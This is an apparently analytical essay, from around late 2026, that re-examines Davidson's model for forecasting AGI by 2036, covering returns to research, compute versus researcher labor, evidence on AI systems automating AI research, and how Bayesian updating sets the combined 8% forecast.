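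A better argument for researcher-years is that they include work on any method of building AI, not only the current one. The size of the largest training run is a natural measure for systems that learn from huge amounts of data, but many early AI researchers wrote rules by hand, and the size of the largest run could become less important again. Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year after Grok 4, although no larger run is known. Unless larger runs went unreported, the improvement came from something other than a record-size training run.

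The same generality means that researcher-years would have grown just as fast if none of the methods had worked. Davidson's isolated forecaster has to accept this limitation, but someone in 2026 who can examine AI systems has little reason to ignore what they can do, even without an agreed threshold for AGI.

### Combining labor and computing power

A forecaster need not choose between people and machines. Among his ideas for future research, Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in

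L^α·C^(1−α),

where L is labor, C is computing power and α is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1. He leaves open how to set the first-trial probability.

If one doubling of labor is worth X doublings of computing power, then labor's weight, α, can be set to X/(X + 1), which is 5/6 when X is 5. Suppose that R measures labor and that the combined input grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field. As seen from the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 9.7% if the largest run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Computing power would have accounted for about three-quarters of the steps between GPT-3 and Grok 4, even though its weight is only 1/6.

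But 4.3% is probably too low an estimate of typical growth. The price of computation fell by about a third each year between 1956 and 2020, so a constant budget bought about 49% more every year, and any field that used computers could benefit. If computing power in a typical field grew by 49% a year and had the same weight, the combined input would grow by 10.6% a year. The two forecasts would then fall to 5.9% and 8.2%. Most fields rely on computing power less than AI does, so a reasonable figure for growth probably lies between 4.3% and 10.6%.

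The formula also assumes that more of either input can always make up for a shortage of the other, so enough computing power could compensate for having almost no researchers. It treats labor and computing power as separate, but they no longer are once AI systems do research themselves.

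## Does research effort turn into technical progress at a steady rate?

The percentage rule works with any exponent m linking R to A, as long as m stays constant. Nobody can check directly whether m is constant for AI as a whole, because A is unmeasured, but economists have compared progress in narrower technologies with the research behind it.

### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) defined research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If φ were 1, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady percentage growth and research productivity would stay level, but they found that it fell in almost every area they studied.

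The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease, where progress meant lower mortality. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues divided investment in research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. That number rose 23-fold after the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson treats as typical, while research productivity fell 41-fold.

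These declines put φ below 1, as Davidson's derivation requires. They also give a rough value for the exponent m, because under steady growth m is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so m is about 5 and φ about 0.8. For the whole economy, the central estimate of m is 0.32, which makes φ about −2.1. So a doubling of cumulative research came with a more than thirtyfold rise in chip density, but only a 25% rise in the economy's productivity.

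None of this tests whether m is stable. When two series both grow exponentially, each is a power of the other, whether or not one causes the other. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the growth model to data for the American economy and estimated φ and the crowding exponent v separately. Research and productivity had risen so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly observations carried about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent ones would. They could not reject a v of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. They think anyone who believes that more researchers raised American productivity needs other reasons for believing it.

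Bloom and colleagues also define an idea as a proportional improvement, a definition they call convenient. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on their work, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again takes more people than it did then. The percentage rule relies on the same convention by measuring A in percentages.

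These results may not apply to AI for two further reasons. First, the chip and crop records come from established industries, whereas a young field starts with borrowed knowledge and can multiply its workforce quickly from a small base. Second, Bloom and colleagues included only cases where they could match an output to the research behind it. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team excluded the falling price of light because it depended on separate work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI progress also depends on separate work, since AI researchers did not design most of the chips they use or write most of the text their systems learned from.

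### Estimates for software and AI

Researchers estimate the exponent for software from a series of output measurements and a series of input measurements. The output is usually algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. The input might be the number of people publishing in the field. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by that of input. A fuller method fits Jones's equation to the whole record, which needs at least four measurements of output, and more if the equation allows for random variation. Both methods give v·m, the exponent on research after allowing for crowding, which economists call the return to research.

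Erdil and colleagues found their best data in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output by converting its gains in playing strength into savings in computation, which gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured input by the number of tests run on its shared testing platform. They estimated a return to research effort of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Dividing the growth rate of output (55% a year) by that of input (23% a year) would have given 2.4, almost three times as much.

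They also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record and checked it against the rest, which is close to a test of whether the exponent is stable. The equation did slightly better than a model that ignored the input. This is modest support for a stable exponent, but it applies to experiments rather than people because the input counts tests.

For each of four other kinds of software, the only data on progress was a single average rate, and the number of published authors served as the measure of research input.

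| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

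A single rate of progress cannot determine the exponents in Jones's equation, so these estimates depend partly on the starting assumptions. Even the wide ranges are too narrow if the equation is wrong. The data can also be very rough. For example, the two-year figure for SAT solvers combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a remark that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. Each of the four estimates uses one number for its whole period, so none of them could reveal a change in the exponent.

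*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, takes a return of 1.25 from the survey and treats the exponent it derives from that figure as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the survey and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Davidson for the research organization Forethought put φ below 1 for software and AI.

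For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, and they define research effort to include computing power as well as people. Other published rates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort also tripled each year in those cases, the returns would be 0.4 and 2.1.

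The choice of input matters even more, and the growth model does not determine which people to count. The staff of the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, compared with Davidson's 11% for AI research as a whole. If efficiency triples each year, the return is 1 when staff also triples, but more than 10 when research grows by 11%. Erdil and colleagues warn that in new fields a narrow count of researchers can grow far faster than a broad one. The choice also affects the forecast directly. If R counted work at the leading companies and tripled every year, each year would contain 26 of Davidson's 4.3% steps instead of 2.5.

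### Progress that depends on larger training runs

The estimates above assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation in small training runs as in large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defends a version of this assumption, because the historical data showed little sign that algorithms had changed how performance improves with scale. That study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

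Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where those gains came from. They removed one innovation at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations had saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but all the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with a generous allowance for untested innovations, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

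The rest seems to depend on the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated to the amount of computation used in 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

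If this is right, measured efficiency can rise for years after a discovery because developers train larger models. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing with every increase in computation. An economist who compared that growth with the number of researchers would credit them with progress that came from bigger budgets. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one old algorithm and be zero against another, so the same R could be consistent with very different exponents.

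Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Research would still increase R and improve algorithms in principle, but no system would get better until training computation increased.

Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favored large scales, which seems too strong. The networks in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the figures for 2023 extrapolate a long way. Researchers may also have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computation each year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers might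 have looked for different algorithms if the supply of computation had been fixed.

Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of A. The OpenAI analysis that Davidson used to compare research with computing power, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), cautions that its 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition may greatly understate progress. The figure measures the reduction in computing power needed for a task that systems could already do, and leaves out the work that made new tasks possible. This omission matters for forecasting AGI, which would have to do many things that no earlier system could.

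### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI researchers need computation to test their ideas. R might still track progress when computation is scarce if more people could make up for the shortage, perhaps by designing better experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, research requires people and computation in fixed proportion. At 1, they combine as in Davidson's formula for a mixed trial, L^α·C^(1−α), and above 1 they replace each other even more easily.

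Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computation becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computation should buy much more of it per employee. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

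The two results have opposite implications, and both use just 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they set it at one third of training computation for every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumption may badly distort the second result, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. Because the second model also controls for training computation, research computation cannot vary independently, and the regression measures little more than how staff numbers moved with relative prices.

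Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, which is another reason to doubt an elasticity of 0. If the number of large experiments had stayed constant and research needed them in fixed proportion to people, hiring would have added nothing, and with φ below 1, progress should have slowed. Either companies ran more useful experiments each year, or people could partly make up for the lack of them.

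To see how fixed proportions would affect the percentage rule, suppose each researcher needs one unit of computation a year. A field has completed 10,000 researcher-years with enough computation, and now has 1,000 researchers and 1,000 units a year. Over the next ten years it does as much useful work as in its whole past, so R doubles, equivalent to 16.5 of Davidson's 4.3% steps.

If the field instead doubles its staff to 2,000 without buying more computation, it does no more useful work than before. But R triples, so the percentage rule gives 26.1 steps, 58% more than the actual progress. The next table compares this case with other elasticities, giving people and computation equal weight.

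| How people and computation combine | Useful researcher-years added in ten years | Equivalent 4.3% steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 10,000 | 16.5 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 14,100 | 20.9 |
| Perfect substitutes | 15,000 | 21.8 |
| Only people matter | 20,000 | 26.1 |

R overstates progress even when computation and people are perfect substitutes, because half of the input has not grown. The error disappears if researchers are the scarce input. For example, if a field needs researchers and computers in fixed proportions and has idle computers, only the supply of researchers limits its progress, so R is the right measure.

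The question was still open in the autumn of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published the following month, leaves the effect of scarce computing power for experiments to future research.

### Findings that would support or break the proxy

R could remain a good proxy even if computation caused most of the progress, as long as computation grew as a fixed power of R. That relationship has probably changed. Suppose the computation available to AI research grew by 49% a year until 2010, about as fast as its price fell, and 4.5-fold a year afterwards, as the computation used in training runs did. If labor has a weight of 5/6 and research always grew by 11% a year, the combined input rose by about 1.5% for each 1% increase in R before 2010 and by 3.2% afterwards. Labor's weight may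 be lower, since one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of 1/3, the rise in combined input for each 1% of R more than triples after 2010.

A change of this kind affects the forecast less than it affects the exponent. If each 1% increase in R counted 2.2 times as much from 2011 onward, the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated at the end of 2020, would rise from 8% to 15%. If the exponent returned to its old value after 2020, the chance would be 7.5%, because all the extra progress would be in the past and would count as failure to reach AGI. Whether the 8% forecast is too low or too high therefore depends on whether computing power keeps growing faster than research.

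The proxy would be better supported if separate periods gave the same exponent, especially if research had grown at different rates in those periods. So far, only Stockfish comes close to providing such evidence. It would also help if adding researchers kept improving algorithms while the size of training runs stayed fixed, but Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results are evidence against this.

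An experiment inside an AI company would test this more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computation or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling the researchers alone produced nearly as much gain as doubling both, R would be a sound measure of effort. If it produced almost no gain, the percentage rule would count growth in R as additional chances of reaching AGI even though that growth had barely advanced the technology.

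## Counting researcher-years when AI systems do research

Nobody has directly counted the researcher-years that people have put into AI. The percentage rule needs only the growth rate of the total, so Davidson estimated that rate from measures that should grow with the number of researchers, such as papers and conference attendance. His estimate was rough in 2021. AI systems have since begun to do part of the research, so forecasters now also have to decide whether to count that work.

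### How fast the field has grown

Davidson prefers 11.4% a year, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers in the 2019 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts about 102,000 AI papers in computer science for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, an average growth of 8.8% a year.

The last column of the table is a new calculation. It gives the chance, as of the end of 2026, of AGI by 2036 if the number of researchers grows at the stated rate from 1956 to 2036.

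| Stand-in for researchers | Period | Yearly growth | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% | 6.8% |
| Headcount, from 10 to 200,000 | 1956–2017 | 17% | 6.2% |
| Headcount, from 10 to 22,400 | 1956–2019 | 13% | 5.5% |
| Peer-reviewed papers, AI Index 2019 | Latest 20 years | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Publications in OECD data | 1980–2019 | 9% | 4.4% |
| Publications in OECD data | Latest 10 years | 3% | 2.0% |
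| Toby Ord's lower and upper bounds | Not stated | 3% to 12% | 2.0% to 5.2% |
| AI papers in computer science, AI Index 2026 | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| AI papers in computer science, AI Index 2026 | 2023–2024 | 6.3% | 3.5% |

The sources give different growth rates even for the same years. In the 2010s, publications grew by 3% a year in the OECD data, while conference attendance grew by 21%. Attendance probably rose faster than the number of researchers, since students, engineers and recruiters go to conferences too. The growth rates calculated from the two headcounts depend on Davidson's guess that there were ten researchers in 1956. If there were fifty, the rate for the smaller headcount falls from 13% to 10%.

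The highest growth rate in the table is seven times the lowest, but the highest forecast is only about 3.4 times the lowest, because faster growth also means more failures before 2027. Errors in the data on researchers therefore change the forecast less than proportionally. The newer paper counts suggest that 11% is somewhat too high for the field as a whole, but the number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown far faster than that.

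### Whose work counts

Undercounting researchers doesn't affect the percentage rule if the missing share stays constant. A database that misses half of all researchers every year still gives the right growth rate, which is all the rule uses. The growth rate is wrong when the missing share changes, and in AI it probably has.

One reason is that companies publish less of their work. Universities produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Yet in 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI considered notable, and universities produced one. Industry's share of the hundred most-cited papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. Paper counts therefore mostly track people who don't build the leading systems, and may miss a growing part of the work of the people who do.

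Counts of authors also tend to leave out engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. In 1956 the same few people could do all of this, but a modern training run needs many specialists who may never publish a paper. If their work raises the level of AI technology, it belongs in R.

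Research on narrow applications creates the opposite problem. The number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, according to a United Nations University summary of the AI Index. Many of their authors use AI to study something else, and their work may do little to bring AGI closer. Patent counts have the same drawback. The number of AI patents granted rose by about 29% a year between 2010 and 2024, but the examples in the AI Index include a system for mapping natural hazards and a virtual reality display. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power.

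To estimate how much this dilution matters, suppose that all AI research in 1956 was relevant to AGI and that the relevant share has since fallen steadily to a tenth. Relevant research then grew by 7.4% a year instead of 11%. If the share keeps falling at the same pace, the forecast drops from 5.0% to 3.9%. The drop is small because the tenfold decline in relevance was spread over seventy years.

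Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Davidson says the growth rate should ideally control for researchers' quality, but none of his sources do this. If the most able people joined early, a headcount overstates how much later recruits add. But higher pay and better training could also have raised average skill. Paper counts may now also overstate growth in the number of researchers, because a researcher who writes faster with the help of a language model can publish more papers.

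### Growth as evidence of progress

The model treats a new researcher only as a source of additional trials. Davidson concedes that it ignores any evidence that rapid growth may provide about the success of earlier research.

The omission could matter more than the trials. Suppose growth as fast as AI's is three times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of AGI by three, which raises the forecast from 5.0% to 13.6%. If such growth is only twice as likely, the forecast rises to 9.5%. By comparison, increasing the growth in researcher numbers from 11% to 30% a year raises the forecast only to 8.3%.

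The factor of three is invented, and a real one would be hard to estimate. Investors and students may move into AI because narrow products make money, whether or not anyone is close to AGI. Excitement can also outpace results, as it did before the funding cuts of the 1970s and late 1980s, now called AI winters. To make a better estimate, a forecaster would need to know how often fields with ambitious goals grew this fast and then failed to reach those goals.

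Davidson's isolated forecaster could still make some use of this evidence, since the thought experiment allows researcher numbers and common sense. But the inference becomes much more direct when the new researchers are AI systems. Their contribution shows some of what AI can do, which is the kind of information the thought experiment was meant to exclude.

### How much research AI systems did by late 2026

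Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. It also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

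The share of code written by AI also depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now says that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code merged into production.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude leads or "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of the work under close human direction. No measured area was fully autonomous.

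These figures, too, are self-reported. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to its employees', so outsiders may soon be able to check such claims.

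OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This judgment also rests on the company's own measurements.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled yet. This is also self-reported, although a company promoting its models has little reason to understate the gain.

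Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments but remains much weaker at choosing goals. In one project, agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the performance gap that Anthropic had defined. The agents then closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

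In another test, models suggested the next step at points where a researcher had gone off course. Anthropic's best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time. At points where the researcher's next step was good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

AI can automate a large share of a project's work and still speed the project up only modestly. Suppose that coding is half of the work and AI does 80% of the coding without taking up any human time. People still have to do 60% of the original work, so the whole project goes at most 1.67 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. Anthropic says it has already met this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

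### What AI labor does to the forecast

To include AI labor in R, a forecaster has to convert it into researcher-years, and counting AI agents gives absurd results. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Running day and night, they worked as many hours as about 130,000 people with ordinary working weeks. This is nearly six times the 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, yet Anthropic did not think AI had doubled even its own pace.

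A better method is to estimate how many human researchers would have produced the same extra progress and express AI's contribution as a multiple of human research labor. The next table applies several multiples to Davidson's formula and central inputs. These calculations are new, not his. In all but the last two rows, the number of human researchers grows by 11% a year and the multiple applies in full from the start of 2027.

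| Effective research labor | Rise in R by the end of 2036 | Equivalent 4.3% steps | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 2.8-fold | 24.8 | 5.0% |
| 1.35 times as much | 3.5-fold | 29.6 | 5.9% |
| Twice as much | 4.7-fold | 36.7 | 7.2% |
| Four times as much | 8.4-fold | 50.4 | 9.6% |
| Ten times as much | 19-fold | 70.4 | 13% |
| A hundred times as much | 185-fold | 124 | 21% |
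| Total doubles every year | 155-fold | 120 | 20% |
| Total grows tenfold every year | 450-million-fold | 473 | 50% |

Amdahl's law gives the multiple of 1.35 if 26% of the work no longer takes any human time. This is only a rough reading of Anthropic's index, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude also saves them time on other work. Reading the share of more than 90% as a tenfold gain would be a worse mistake, because people still closely direct most of that work.

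Even a tenfold increase in research labor raises the forecast only from 5% to 13%, mainly because the rule assigns the same chance to each percentage increase in R. Over the ten years, the field completes ten times as many researcher-years as it would have without AI. These are added to seventy years of past work, so R rises 19-fold instead of 2.8-fold. That amounts to only 2.8 times as many 1% increases.

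Past failures reduce the forecast further, because by the end of 2026 they have lowered the estimated chance per step from 1/300 to about 1/473. The tenfold increase would give a 21% chance of AGI by 2036 if the chance per step had stayed at 1/300, and 13.8% if it stayed at 1/473 after 2026. Each later failure lowers the chance per step a little more, which brings the forecast down to 13.0%.

A sudden gain in labor also has most of its effect at once. With ten times the labor, R more than doubles in 2027, which amounts to 17.6 steps and a 3.6% chance of AGI that year. By 2036, R has grown so much that the larger workforce adds only 3.7 steps that year, compared with 2.5 without AI. The yearly chance stays high only if AI's contribution keeps multiplying. The last row of the table shows how extreme this growth must be for the model to give even odds of AGI within a decade.

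Several of these forecasts are probably too high, even if the model is right. If only industry gains from AI, and industry does 11.5% of research (its share of papers), a tenfold gain there raises the forecast to 7.3% rather than 13%. Many copies of the same AI system may also duplicate one another's work. If the crowding exponent is 0.5, meaning that four times the labor produces only twice the progress, the tenfold gain gives a forecast of about 10%. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also lower the forecast.

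### Counting the thing to be predicted

The larger multiples raise a more basic problem, because a system that could replace researchers outright would already meet much of Davidson's definition of AGI. AI research involves many demanding cognitive tasks, including mathematics, programming, writing, planning and judging which problems matter.

Amdahl's law relates how much AI speeds up research to the share of the work it has taken over. If people spend all their time on whatever AI cannot do, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is that share. Taking over half of the work doubles the pace, while a tenfold gain requires 90% and a hundredfold gain 99%. Very large increases in R therefore become possible only once AI can do nearly everything that researchers do.

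With a hundredfold gain, the model's answer no longer makes sense. It gives a 79% chance that AGI will *not* arrive by 2036, even though the calculation assumes that AI can already do 99% of AI research. The model treats the AI systems as extra workers with the same small chance of success per step as the researchers of 1956. It cannot account for the fact that the existence of such systems is strong evidence that AGI is close.

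Leaving AI labor out of R does not solve the problem. Suppose AI systems became so good that companies dismissed all their human researchers at the end of 2030. The count of human researcher-years would stop rising, so there would be no further trials, and the rule would give AGI no chance of arriving after that. A company that merely stopped hiring because AI could do the work would also wrongly lower the forecast chance of AGI.

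The circularity is only partial. An automated researcher might be excellent at programming and experiments but poor at teaching, negotiation or medical diagnosis. It might also cost more than the people it replaced, and so fail Davidson's condition on cost. AI could therefore do most AI research for a period while AGI is still some way off. Anthropic expects the skills needed for automated AI research to carry over to the rest of science, which would make this period short, but nobody has been able to test that yet.

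Counting AI's contribution as labor is reasonable while AI mainly helps people work faster, as it still appeared to do in autumn 2026. An increase of less than twofold adds at most about two percentage points to the forecast, well within the uncertainty about the first-trial probability. As AI takes over more of the work, adding its share to R becomes less useful than treating that share as evidence of capability. Sarma and colleagues recommend the latter, proposing that forecasters revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

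They also think the companies are best placed to measure that share, and that outside estimates based on indirect signs are far less reliable. Davidson's 11% is based on papers and conference attendance, which cannot be used to measure the share.

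## Can a constant chance be tested against the record?

The record so far contains one relevant outcome, the absence of AGI. This does little to show which rule for counting effort is right, because both rules made it more likely than not. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year rule gave an 82% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2020. The percentage rule, with research growing by 11% a year, gave 65%.

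If the forecaster starts with 50% on each rule, Bayes' rule updates the weights in proportion to these figures, 82 to 65, which gives 56% for calendar years and 44% for researcher-years. Davidson also reports 44%. Six more years without AGI barely change the weights. By the end of 2026, the chance of no AGI has fallen to 81% under the calendar-year rule and 63% under the researcher-year rule, and the weight on researcher-years still rounds to 44%.

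Even an endless run of failures would not decide between the two rules. After very many trials, the chance of having seen no AGI falls in inverse proportion to the number of trials under both rules, and the percentage rule counts 2.48 trials a year while the other counts one. The weight on researcher-years would therefore level off at 29%, even if research grew by 11% a year forever.

Davidson compared other rules with the calendar-year rule in the same way, giving the two rules in each pair equal starting weights. For rules that depend on computing power, he assumed a $100 billion training run by 2036.

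| Rule paired with calendar years | Its weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036, weights fixed at 50% | AGI by 2036, weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth | 38% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Researcher-years, 21% growth, start date 2000 | 48% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Computing power, X = 5 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Computing power, X = 1 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
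| Lifetime anchor | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 55% | 13% | 14% |

The record counts heavily against only the rule that treats a doubling of computing power as worth a full doubling of research (X = 1). That rule gave roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 2020 without AGI. The evolutionary anchor gains weight because its count of failures starts so late that few had accumulated.

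The absence of AGI is evidence against any rule that gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020, whether its chance per trial is constant or changing. It doesn't show whether the chance per trial is constant, because a rising chance fits the record just as well if it starts low enough.

The record isn't much more useful for estimating the first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, with calendar years as trials. After 64 failures, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. The weight on 1/10 has fallen from a third to 7%, but the weights on 1/100 and 1/1,000, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, still differ by less than a factor of two.

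### Why the weights have to change

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through examples with a button. Suppose a secret coin flip determines whether each press of the button has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a sound. The first press then has a 40.5% chance. If it is silent, the chance that the button has the 80% setting falls from 50% to 17%, and the next press has only a 14% chance.

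Someone who ignores this ends up with contradictory probabilities. Suppose the two settings are now a 50% chance of a sound per press and no chance at all. If the weights stay fixed at one half, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the probability of three silent presses in a row is 42%. But the same person gives a 50% chance to the setting that never makes a sound, so the probability of three silent presses must be at least 50%. The correct figure is 56%. Anyone who bet on both sets of probabilities could be guaranteed to lose money.

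The calculation treats the possibility that AGI is impossible as one more rule, with a zero chance of success on every trial. Each failure increases the weight on this rule, and the increase is larger when the competing rule gave a higher chance of success. The next table, from Davidson's calendar-year calculations, starts with a 20% weight on impossibility.

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036 without this allowance |
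|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the forecast, because a forecaster who thought AGI would be easy and then saw 64 years of failure has to conclude that it is probably impossible. Davidson finds that conclusion implausible, which he takes as strong grounds for keeping the first-trial probability under 1/20 and much weaker grounds for keeping it under 1/100. This is a sensible check on whether someone's judgments are consistent, but it depends on his view that six decades of failure should not be so discouraging.

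The starting weight on impossibility is also a judgment. Davidson keeps it fairly small for AGI because most experts consider AGI feasible in principle and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. For alchemists trying to turn lead into gold, he would start with a much larger weight and count failures from a much earlier date. The framework would therefore make the philosopher's stone look likely, as some critics worry, only if someone used the same inputs for it as for AGI.

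### The combined forecast of 8%

Davidson's overall forecast gives 30% weight to calendar years, 30% to researcher-years, 30% to computing power and 10% to AGI being impossible. He chose these weights by intuition. The 30% for computing power covers three rules. The central forecast assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036. The last three columns of the table are new calculations from these inputs.

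| Rule | Starting weight | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 under the rule | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Computing power, X = 5 | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Evolutionary anchor | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

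The contributions add up to 7.4%. Davidson reports 7.5% in his detailed table and 8% in his summary. With the starting weights unchanged, the total would be 7.6%, so the reweighting lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points.

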